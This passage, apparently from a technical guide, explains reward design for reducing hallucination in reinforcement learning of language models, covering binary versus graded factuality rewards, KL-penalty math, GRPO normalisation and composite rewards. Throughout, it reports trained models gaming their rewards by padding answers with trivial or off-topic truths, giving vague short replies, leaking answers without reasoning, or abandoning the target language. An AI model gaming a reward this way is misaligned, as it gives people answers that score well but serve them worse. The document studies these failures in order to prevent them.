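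The policies were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, reasoning models that had already completed their ordinary training. The table compares them before and after GRPO with each reward. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that are unsupported in long answers, or the share of answers that are wrong for short questions. AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness by having a judge model compare answers, and its score is a win rate adjusted for length.

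| | 8B, before | 8B, VeriScore | 8B, Binary RAR | 4B, before | 4B, VeriScore | 4B, Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% | 66.2% | 46.9% | 37.7% |
| Hallucination, short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% | 68.7% | 62.2% | 41.9% |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 | 41.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 57.5 | 58.2 |

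In long answers, the 8B model hallucinated less with Binary RAR than with VeriScore, but by only 3.1 percentage points, and almost all of that difference came from biographies (45.8% against 51.7%). On WildHallucination, which asks about many kinds of people, places and things, the rates were nearly equal, at 29.2% with Binary RAR and 29.5% with VeriScore. The differences were larger in short answers and on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore run lost 12.5 points. With the 4B model, by contrast, the gap in long-answer hallucination was wide and the loss on AlpacaEval was smaller. VeriScore did better on one general test, IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. The 8B model's score rose from 87.2 to 88.7 with VeriScore and fell to 85.2 with Binary RAR.

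Chen and colleagues also counted claims to see whether the 8B model had become more accurate by saying less. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the average number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in false claims.

On short questions, the model learned to abstain after training, declining to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions about people and things of varying fame, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, the difficult science test. Wrong answers on PopQA fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. The published rates imply that right answers also fell, from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from 49% to 44% on GPQA. When the prompt required an answer to every question, the model scored slightly higher than before on both tests, so it had not forgotten these facts.

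### What else changed along with the scale

Binary RAR penalizes only contradicted claims, while VeriScore also penalizes claims the search fails to confirm. Binary RAR also judges the response as a whole. Chen and colleagues therefore tested three rewards that share some of these properties.

- Binary VeriScore gives 1 if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold of 0.5. The policy still exploited the score's sensitivity to style, and the model became less useful.
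- Conflict-only VeriScore gives the share of claims that the documents do not contradict. The policy added true statements of little relevance, and its AlpacaEval score fell.
- Rating-based RAR uses the same verifier as Binary RAR but asks for a rating from 0 to 10, which expresses how confident the verifier is that the response has no factual error. The policy learned the styles that the verifier tends to rate highly.

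Rating-based RAR comes closest to testing the reward scale directly, because it still checks the whole response and changes little besides the scale. Its failure supports using a binary verdict. The failure of Binary VeriScore shows that making the reward binary is not enough by itself. However, its threshold of 0.5 is far from all-or-nothing, since a response with half its claims unsupported still gets the full reward.

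The graded baseline also rewarded only precision, the share of claims that were supported, with no terms for detail or relevance. It followed the VeriScore reward developed by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but their version included both terms, and the judge in their test slightly preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. The drop in AlpacaEval is therefore strong evidence against rewarding precision alone, but weaker evidence against graded rewards in general.

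The VeriScore run was also shorter, at 1,000 steps rather than the 2,000 typical of the others, because Chen and colleagues stopped training when the score on any general test fell by more than 10%. With more training, the VeriScore model might have caught up on hallucination, but its AlpacaEval score would probably have fallen further.

### Why the KL penalty protects error-free answers

The 2026 version of Chen and colleagues' paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers more models and adds a proof that Binary RAR makes responses with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free responses. This property follows from the KL penalty, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) sets out the mathematics.

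Let π₀ be the starting policy and q any policy that training might reach. For a given prompt, define a third distribution p by

p(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · [ log p(y) − log π₀(y) + log Z ]. Substituting this into the training goal cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

E[r] − β · KL( q ‖ π₀ ) = β · log Z − β · KL( q ‖ p )

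Only the last term depends on q. It is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so p is the best possible policy. In other words, the optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. For any two responses, the odds become

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) · exp( (r₁ − r₂)/β )

Under a binary reward, two error-free responses both earn 1, so the exponent is zero and their odds stay the same. If the starting model was three times as likely to give a detailed error-free answer as a brief one, the optimal policy is too. Traits the reward doesn't measure, such as tone or structure, stay as common among error-free responses as they were before training.

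A graded reward changes these odds. Suppose two equally likely responses score 0.9 and 1.0, and β is 0.1. The odds of the first against the second become exp(−1) to 1, or about 0.37 to 1. This is reasonable if the first response lost 0.1 for a false claim. But the search may have failed to confirm a true claim, and then the policy moves away from a good answer for no reason. The weights used in practice are far smaller. At β = 0.001, which Chen and colleagues used for the 8B model, a score difference of 0.01 turns even odds into about 22,000 to 1.

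The binary reward also ignores differences among flawed answers. A biography with one wrong date and an entirely invented one both earn 0, so the optimal policy lowers their probabilities by the same factor.

The formula also shows how a reward that scores a right answer and "I don't know" equally can teach a model to abstain selectively. With a small β, the optimal policy is almost exactly the starting policy with its wrong answers removed. The table applies this to two invented questions.

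| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar question, before | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Familiar question, after | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Unfamiliar question, before | 2% | 93% | 5% |
| Unfamiliar question, after | 29% | 0% | 71% |

After training, the model mostly abstains only on questions where it rarely had the right answer before. The KL penalty produces this pattern by keeping right answers and abstentions in their old proportion. The reward alone wouldn't produce it, since a policy that always answers "I don't know" would also earn the maximum. The model must also sometimes abstain before training, because training multiplies the probabilities it already has and can't raise one that is zero.

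A real network may not be able to represent the ideal optimum that the theorem describes. Dymetman gives a toy example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate policy keeps the valid outputs close to their original proportions but produces an invalid one 7% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single valid output and is invalid only 2% of the time. If the network can represent only these two policies, the second scores higher on the training objective whenever β is below about 0.064. A very low β can therefore cause mode collapse even though the theoretical optimum would preserve variety.

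### How GRPO enlarges small differences

GRPO makes graded rewards even more sensitive to small differences, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose four responses have factual precisions of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86. The mean is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.022, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give the same advantages, so gaps of 0.02 between responses affect the update as much as gaps of 0.2.

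In a response with 50 claims, changing one verdict changes precision by 0.02. The four responses in the first group could therefore be equally accurate, with scores that differ only because the verifier made slightly different mistakes. Under an all-or-nothing reward, four error-free responses all earn 1, and the group has no effect on the policy. But an all-or-nothing reward can still be noisy. If the verifier wrongly finds a contradiction in one of eight good responses, that response gets an advantage of −2.65.

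Random mistakes of either kind tend to cancel out over many prompts, as in Wilson and colleagues' test with reversed rewards, but a small, consistent preference, such as one for vague claims over exact dates, persists. If the responses in a group are otherwise equal, that preference alone determines their ranking, and GRPO's normalization makes the small differences in reward count as much as large ones.

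A designer can leave out the division by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages in the first group a tenth the size of those in the second. But this also slows learning when the small differences are real.

### Reward models that separate equally good answers

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, found the same problem in reward models, which are neural networks that estimate the quality of a response, usually after training on human preferences. They call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses. In one of their examples, the request is "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". A popular reward model, Skywork V1, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3, Barbora Strýcová −1.7, Hsieh Su-wei −8.2 and Juan Sebastián Cabal −15.4, although all four won a title that year. If these answers formed a GRPO group, Djokovic's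 advantage would be 0.93 and Cabal's −1.52, so training would make a correct answer less likely. The model also gave another winner, Robert Farah, a lower score (−19.3) than Jack Sock (−18.8), who did not win a title.

Viswanathan and colleagues replace the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy with two others. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two unequal responses scores higher. Specificity is the chance that two equally good responses get the same score. Both measures treat score gaps smaller than a tolerance ε as ties. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83.3% on the Wimbledon answers but a specificity of only 25%. Standard tests of reward models measure mostly discriminative ability, so they can miss that a model gives different scores to equally good responses.

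A simplified model shows how a reward can rank perfectly and still be oversensitive. Suppose quality has two levels, 0 and 1, and the reward equals the level plus noise spread evenly between −½ and ½. Good responses always outscore bad ones, but two good responses almost never tie. Treating small gaps as ties gives

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

A larger tolerance improves specificity but worsens discriminative ability. Their average peaks at 5/6 when ε = ⅔, where specificity is 78% and discriminative ability is 89%. If the designer instead converts the reward to 0 or 1 with a threshold at ½, both measures reach 100%. The proof assumes that quality comes in distinct levels, that the noise is smaller than half the gap between them, and that the designer knows where to set the threshold.

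In practice, nobody knows the right cut, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate it with Monte Carlo dropout, which scores a response repeatedly while switching off random parts of the reward model. The spread of the scores indicates how uncertain the reward model's score is. Their algorithm uses this uncertainty to sort responses into clusters and gives every response in a cluster the same reward. The reward model needs no further training.

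On a set of questions with several correct answers, clustering consistently improved specificity but slightly reduced discriminative ability. In one training experiment, the reward combined instruction following with an irrelevant style preference. Training on the raw reward exaggerated the style and worsened instruction following, while training on the clustered reward preserved instruction following. In a more realistic experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues trained on unlabelled prompts and tested instruction following and mathematics. Clustered rewards were never significantly worse than raw ones and were often much better.

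These results add a condition to Razin and colleagues' finding that training slows down when rewards vary little. The variation has to separate better responses from worse ones, because different rewards for equally good responses train the policy on irrelevant differences.

The experiments used general reward models, so they are only indirect evidence about claim-based scores. A designer could apply the same idea to factual precision by checking one response several times. If the score changes by 0.05 between checks, responses at 0.80 and 0.84 belong in the same cluster. Binary RAR has only two clusters, one for responses with no contradictions and one for responses with at least one. Clusters based on the score's uncertainty can rank a half-true answer above an invented one, which Binary RAR cannot do.

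### Long answers rarely pass

An all-or-nothing reward becomes harder to earn as an answer makes more claims. If each claim is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, an answer with n claims has no errors with probability 0.95ⁿ. The last column gives the chance that all eight responses in a GRPO group get the same reward, in which case the policy has nothing to learn from that group.

| Claims in the answer | Chance of no error | Chance of a uniform group |
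|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 66% |
| 5 | 77% | 13% |
| 20 | 36% | 3% |
| 50 | 8% | 53% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |

For answers of about 20 claims, the all-or-nothing reward works well, because most groups contain both passes and failures. At 50 claims, more than half of the groups are wasted because all their answers get the same reward, and at 100 claims nearly all are. Factual precision would still distinguish an answer with 48 correct claims from one with 45. Chen and colleagues did not use Binary RAR to choose training examples for their supervised and DPO baselines, because too many prompts gave only zeros or only ones.

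By this calculation, Binary RAR should have failed on biographies, since less than a third of the starting model's claims were correct. It could still learn partly because it penalizes only contradictions, which are much rarer than unsupported claims. Song and colleagues' annotators found a contradiction rate of 2.8%, at which a 30-claim answer would pass 43% of the time. In addition, the training prompts were ordinary user requests, which may be easier than biographies of obscure people.

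This leniency could have taught the model to invent details that no stored page mentions, but the test results suggest that it mostly did not. Chen and colleagues tested long answers with a different verifier and a stricter rule that counted every unsupported claim as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate still fell by 39%.

The all-or-nothing reward also favours short answers. If every claim is right 95% of the time, plain precision averages 0.95 at any length, while the all-or-nothing reward averages 0.60 for a 10-claim answer and 0.08 for a 50-claim one. The preference for short answers remains even though, under the theorem about error-free responses, the optimal policy keeps the starting model's odds between any two error-free answers. If the starting model writes 10-claim and 50-claim answers equally often, far more of the short ones are error-free. The optimal policy therefore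 produces short answers nearly eight times as often as long ones.

When Chen and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty, β, to 0.001, the policy learned to earn the reward with very short, uninformative responses, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising β to 0.003 stopped this. Their claim, in a summary for general readers, that models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers therefore depends on the weight of the penalty.

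Chen and colleagues don't name the model in this test, but it was probably Qwen3-4B, because 0.003 is the weight they chose for that model's main run. Qwen3-8B kept its AlpacaEval score in its main run with a weight of 0.001, which had failed in the test. A weight that is safe for one model may therefore be too low for another, so a designer should track answer length and the number of correct claims when changing models.

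The VeriScore reward failed differently, in that the 8B model trained on it wrote trivially true general statements or added correct information that the prompt had not asked for. Such additions can raise the share of supported claims. Under Binary RAR, an extra claim can never raise the reward and may lose it, which gives the policy no incentive to pad its answers.

### A second comparison of the two rewards

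In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with each reward as baselines for their own method. They measured F1@K, which combines precision with the number of supported claims, on five sets of prompts that call for long answers. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
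| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Each reward did better than the other on two models, and the gap was never more than 0.7 points. The choice of model mattered much more, since both rewards raised Llama's score by more than 6 points but barely changed the scores of the two smaller Qwen models.

F1@K comes from VeriScore and gives credit for length, so it should favour the VeriScore reward, but this doesn't explain why Binary RAR hardly improved Qwen3-8B. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model's biographies went from 8.8 correct claims out of 30.0 before training to 8.6 out of 13.6 after, which would raise F1@K from about 35 to 51 if K were 20. In Luo and colleagues' test, the same model's score on biographies went from 39.9 to 40.1, so their run evidently did not remove false claims on a similar scale. Differences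 in training or in the evidence could be responsible, and researchers often tune a baseline less carefully than their own method. Until another group reproduces the large reductions in false claims, Binary RAR's advantage in factuality rests mainly on the original experiments.

Luo and colleagues' own method applies a binary verdict to smaller pieces of text, the steps of a model's reasoning. It scores each step by its share of supported claims and converts the score into a label such as "reliable" or "unreliable". GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then rewrites the final answer to remove or tone down whatever came from unreliable steps. The policy learns by imitation to write the labels itself and to answer accordingly. In a check of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. After training on such examples, Qwen3-8B scored 69.1 on the five sets of prompts, about 3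 points higher than with either reward. A false step affects only the content that depends on it, so a long answer can keep its correct parts.

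## Combining several scores into one reward

GRPO needs a single number for each response, but no single score measures everything a reader wants from an answer. Factual precision and relevance to the question, for example, need separate scores. Designers therefore combine several scores into a composite reward, and the formula they choose determines how much of one quality the model can give up to gain another. The table shows the main ways to combine a precision score P and a relevance score V.

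| Form | Example | What the model can trade away |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | P + μ · V | Either score for the other, at a rate the weight μ fixes |
| Product | P · V | Part of either score for the other, but a zero in one leaves nothing |
| Gate | P if V is at least t, otherwise 0 | Relevance above the threshold t, but none below it |
| Hard constraint | −1 if the format is wrong, otherwise P + μ · V | Never the format, if every well-formed response earns more than −1 |
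| Separate normalisation | P and V each rescaled within the group, then added | Either score for the other, at a rate that depends on how much each varies in the group |

### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues combine a weighted sum with a hard constraint. A response with F supported claims out of T earns

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

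A response that does not put its reasoning and its answer between the required tags earns −1, whatever it contains. The logarithm makes each additional supported claim worth less than the one before. For the third term, the judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that training started from, and it compares the policy's answer with its own answer to the same prompt. This term therefore measures whether training has made the model less helpful.

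The relevance term addresses a problem from early experiments, where the model could score well on precision and detail by listing correct facts that didn't answer the question. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The table shows what each term contributed, averaged over six test sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, a stronger judge than the one used in training, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

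| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
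| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone made the model more accurate but lowered its win rate with the judge. Adding the detail term improved both factuality measures but lowered the win rate further, because the model padded its answers with true general statements that had little to do with the question. The relevance term lowered precision by 1.6 points compared with rewarding precision alone and raised the win rate by almost 11 points.

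The detail term is too small to explain all of the drop to 36.9%. For an answer with 8 of 10 claims supported, one more true claim raises the precision term by 0.023 and the detail term, at λ = 0.01, by only 0.001. Most of the incentive to add safe facts therefore came from the precision term. Chance differences between runs may also have contributed, since the table gives one result per setting. The evidence for the detail term's effect is better in the three runs with a relevance reward, where the number of supported claims rose steadily with λ.

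Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose λ = 0 and μ = 0.1 for their main model. They consider λ = 0.01 equally reasonable for someone who prefers fuller answers and accepts some loosely related material.

### When an off-topic answer wins

Suppose a policy answers "Who was Emmy Noether?" twice. One answer stays on topic and has 8 of its 10 claims supported. The other lists 30 facts about abstract algebra, all of them supported. The judge prefers only the on-topic answer to the reference. With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, the rewards are

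on-topic: 8/11 + 0.01 · log 9 + 0.1 = 0.85

off-topic: 30/31 + 0.01 · log 31 + 0 = 1.00

The off-topic answer scores higher, and μ would have to exceed about 0.25 to reverse the order. Without the detail term, the off-topic answer still scores higher, 0.97 to 0.83. If λ is raised to 0.1, μ would have to exceed about 0.36.

A larger μ, however, can let the judge's preference outweigh factual support. At μ = 0.3, an answer with only 5 of 10 claims supported earns 0.77 if the judge prefers it, while an answer with 8 of 10 supported earns 0.75 if the judge doesn't. The policy could then earn more by giving up three supported claims in ten to win the preference of an 8-billion-parameter judge. At μ = 0.1, the less accurate answer would earn only 0.57.

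Setting μ = 0.1 probably worked in the experiment because GRPO compares only the responses that the policy samples. A model that starts out answering the question rarely produces the algebra lecture, and a bonus of 0.1 is enough to decide between responses of similar precision. But if a group did contain the lecture, training would reinforce it.

A gate, which counts precision and detail only when the judge prefers the answer, removes this risk without requiring a choice of μ. The on-topic answer then gets 0.75 and the off-topic one gets 0, however many true facts it lists. But an accurate answer that narrowly loses the comparison also gets 0. The judge's mistakes matter more, because a wrong rejection removes the whole reward instead of 0.1. If the policy wins only 20% of its comparisons, all four responses in a group lose 41% of the time, and the group then provides no gradient.

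The direction of the gate also matters. If the relevance bonus counted only for answers with at least 70% precision, the off-topic answer would keep its 1.00 and still win. The easily raised score has to depend on the one the model would otherwise neglect.

### A search agent that improved its behaviour and lost accuracy

Verma describes a weighted sum that failed over the course of a long run. He was training a search agent, a language model that answers questions by sending queries to a search tool and reading the results. Its reward added five terms:

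- correctness, measured by the overlap in words between the answer and the reference answer
- grounding, the overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages
- a penalty for the number of searches
- a penalty for repeated queries
- a penalty for malformed tool calls

At step 500, about 26.8% of the agent's answers to held-out questions matched the reference exactly. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50 and grounding about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Verma writes that the behavioural scores and accuracy began to diverge at about step 1,302, although in his own figures accuracy had already dropped by step 1,000. At step 1,302 the responses also grew so long that the software cut them off. He doubled the maximum length, but the collapse returned at step 1,416.

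He attributes the failure to every term giving reward whether or not the answer was right. Searching once and repeating words from the passages is easier than answering correctly, so the policy learned to do those things and its correctness fell. Changing the weights would change which mix of behaviours earned the most reward, but the easy points would still be available.

Verma therefore changed the form of the reward. With C for correctness and B for the sum of the four behavioural terms, it became

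R = C + C · σ(C) · B

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The factor C · σ(C) is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.17 at C = 0.3, 0.31 at C = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Suppose one answer has C = 0.3 and B = 0.4, and another has C = 0.5 and B = 0. The linear sum favours the first by 0.70 to 0.50, while the gated reward favours the second by 0.50 to 0.37.

Verma prefers this smooth gate to a 0/1 switch for two reasons. The sounder one is that it gives partly right answers some credit for good behaviour, so rewards can still differ within a group that has no perfect answer. The other is that it keeps the reward differentiable, which makes no difference in GRPO because GRPO treats the reward as a fixed number.

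The gate also switches off the penalties when an answer is wrong, so an agent that is going to be wrong anyway can repeat queries freely. Worse, if the penalties on a perfect answer add up to more than about 1.37, it gets a lower reward than a wrong one, much as an overweighted Brier term can favour wrong answers. For web agents, Verma recommends gating only extras such as efficiency and leaving the terms for format, safety and repetition outside the gate, which avoids the first problem. He also warns that when almost every answer is wrong, the gate stays shut and the model learns nothing from the behavioural terms. Such a model needs supervised training or partial credit first.

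Verma's ablations partly support the gate. A run with the same terms but no gate didn't collapse, but it did worse than the gated run. A run that rewarded correctness alone collapsed into repeated tool calls, and Verma stopped it at about step 600, so the behavioural terms were useful too. The tests that removed one behavioural term at a time are mostly unfinished. The gated agent's best checkpoint averaged 30.8% on one evaluation and about 23.1% on another, and Verma doesn't resolve the conflict. The linear run's 26.8% lies between the two. His account is good evidence of how a linear sum fails, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy the gate adds.

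### Penalties for known tricks

A designer who already knows how a model cheats can subtract a penalty for each trick. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions. The model had to reason inside one pair of tags and give a letter inside another. It could cheat by stating the answer in the reasoning block without any reasoning, or by writing its reasoning outside the block. The reward is

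R = 1.0 · correctness − 0.5 · leak − 0.3 · preamble

Correctness is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both are wrong. A small model measures the leak by comparing the reasoning block with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". The leak penalty equals the highest similarity if that exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. The preamble penalty is a fixed amount for writing too many words before the reasoning block.

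These weights make cheating less rewarding but don't rule it out. At a similarity of 0.6, a leak lowers the reward by 0.3 points, so skipping the reasoning increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 30 percentage points.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions from MedQA, a dataset based on medical licensing exams. They tested the models on another 200 MedQA questions and on 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro. The hacking rate is the share of responses that show either trick.

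| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA hacking | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned without penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, original | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned without penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Fine-tuned with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |

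The penalties clearly helped Qwen follow the format. Llama improved slightly on MedQA, but on the unfamiliar questions the version with penalties had the lowest accuracy and the highest hacking rate of the three. With 200 questions per test, differences of a few points in accuracy could be due to chance.

The hacking rate also uses the same phrase comparison and word count as the penalties, so it would miss an answer leaked in new words. In a separate check with several thresholds, the penalties cut violations from 13% to 2% of responses. Nearly all of the violations were preambles. Leaks made up at most 1% even without the penalties, so the leak penalty remains largely untested.

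### How one term drowns the others

In a weighted sum, a term's influence depends on its weight and on how much it varies between responses. The table shows four responses to one prompt. Each has a precision of 0.9 or 0.7 and a helpfulness score of 0 or 2 from a reward model. Both terms have a weight of 1.

| Precision | Helpfulness | Sum | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, normalised separately |
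|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.9 | 1.09 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | −1.09 | −2 |

When GRPO adds the terms before normalizing, helpfulness determines the sign of every advantage, and precision shifts the advantage by only about 0.2. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that if the terms are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a term and the advantage equals the term's standard deviation divided by that of the sum. Here the standard deviations are 0.1 for precision, 1 for helpfulness and 1.005 for the sum, so the correlations are 0.10 for precision and 0.995 for helpfulness.

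Their remedy is to subtract each term's group mean and divide by its standard deviation before adding the terms. Each of K uncorrelated terms then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two terms. Multiplying a score by ten no longer changes the advantage, so a designer can combine scores without matching their scales.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into simple Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability, which varied more. Under ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese, and one English sentence scored 0.99 for readability. A judge preferred its output to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time. Normalising each reward separately raised both scores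 slightly, and the judge then preferred the trained model's output 68.8% of the time.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, proposes the same remedy, normalising each reward separately, for a different reason. Suppose a group has two responses and two 0/1 rewards. If one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. With separate normalisation, earning both rewards gives twice the advantage of earning one. GDPO then multiplies each normalised reward by its weight, adds the results, and rescales the totals across the whole batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards.

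In one test, models learned to call software tools from a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but 0% correct format.

In mathematics, Liu and colleagues rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five tests, GDPO broke the length limit less often than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equal in one. *Two is better than one* (2026) found a similar benefit without labels, using one reward based on agreement between answers and another based on self-certainty. Accuracy stayed at its peak when the two rewards were normalised separately, but gradually declined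 when they were summed before normalisation.

Normalising each score separately still adds them into one number afterwards, so the model can still give up some of one score to gain on another. In the table, the accurate but unhelpful response ties with the helpful but less accurate one. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that summing the scores before normalising gives equal advantages to any two responses with equal weighted totals. Separate normalisation breaks those ties but gives equal advantages to other pairs of responses.

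GDPO can also enlarge noise. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) describes groups in which every response passes the format check and the length scores range only from 0.61 to 0.76. GDPO stretches these small differences to the same size as any other term's. The paper gives this as one possible reason its own method scored higher than GDPO, but does not test it separately.

Normalising each term separately also does not protect a term that must never fail. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for dementia care, objects that GDPO treats safety as one of five normalised terms. If one response in four breaks a safety rule, its safety advantage is −1.73. An advantage of 0.5 on each of the other four terms would outweigh that, and training would make the unsafe response more likely.

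A hard constraint prevents this, but in ordinary GRPO its penalty can almost erase the differences in the other terms. In a group of three, rewards of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If a malformed fourth response receives −1, the advantages of the first three become 0.51, 0.58 and 0.64, so the update hardly distinguishes between them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation. They also teach the format beforehand through supervised training, so that malformed responses are rare.

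Verma tested four variants of his own version of separate normalisation on the search agent, and none beat the gated sum. He thinks this is because good searching raises both correctness and cost, so the two signals partly cancel when they are scaled to equal size. He also argues that correctness should dominate, which equal scaling prevents. One variant ran out of memory and another was unstable, so this is weaker evidence than if all four had run properly and still lost. Separate normalisation is better suited to terms of similar importance on unrelated scales than to one main goal and several minor ones.

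### Choosing the weights

Many designers start with round weights and give correctness the largest. Bin Tarek and Beheshti used 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example for TRL, an open-source training library, that normalises each reward separately and then weights correctness at 1.0 and format at 0.5. Round weights are easy to choose and explain, but without normalisation they are a poor guide to how much each term will influence training.

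Designers can also train with several weights and compare the results on a measure outside the reward, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did with GPT-4o's preferences. This tests the outcome they care about, but each setting requires a full training run. Changing a weight can also have little effect over a wide range. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on their length reward from 1.0 to 0.75 and then 0.5, the share of overlong answers to AIME competition problems changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only at 0.25. Keeping an answer short is much easier than solving the problem, so the model learned it first at almost any weight.

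A gate worked better in that case. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, and the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the gate, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers, so the weight could be used to control that share.

Weights can also change during training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) multiplies each reward's weight by a factor that depends on how far the model has already mastered that reward. GDPO is the special case where the factor is always 1. This method directs training towards the rewards that still have room to improve, but adds another setting to tune.

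Before any of these, a designer can calculate the reward for a few bad responses by hand. The off-topic answer about algebra gives a lower limit for μ, and the answer with half its claims unsupported shows what a high μ would allow. This takes no computing time, but it covers only the failures the designer thinks of.

Verma recommends logging every term separately during training and checking how much each one contributes, since a term with a small weight can still dominate. For example, if half the responses in a group beat the reference, a relevance bonus with μ = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.05. If precision has a standard deviation of 0.10 in the same group, the bonus has half as much influence on the advantage as precision does, even though its weight is only a tenth as large.

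## Why optimising an imperfect score goes wrong

Training may raise the reward without making the answers more truthful, however the designer combines the scores. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording of Goodhart's law came later, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For a factuality reward, the regularity is that higher-scoring answers tend to be more truthful, and the pressure comes from training the model to score higher.

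Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The table gives an example of each.

| Mechanism | How the score and the goal come apart | Factuality example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects errors that raised the score | The best-scoring of 100 biographies is partly the one whose false claims the verifier happened to miss |
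| Extremal | Very high scores occur in unusual cases, where the normal relationship fails | Among ordinary answers, more support for the claims means a better answer, but a list of trivial truths scores highest of all |
| Causal | An intervention changes the score without changing the goal | Careful writers both check facts and cite sources, but a model rewarded for citations adds them without checking anything |
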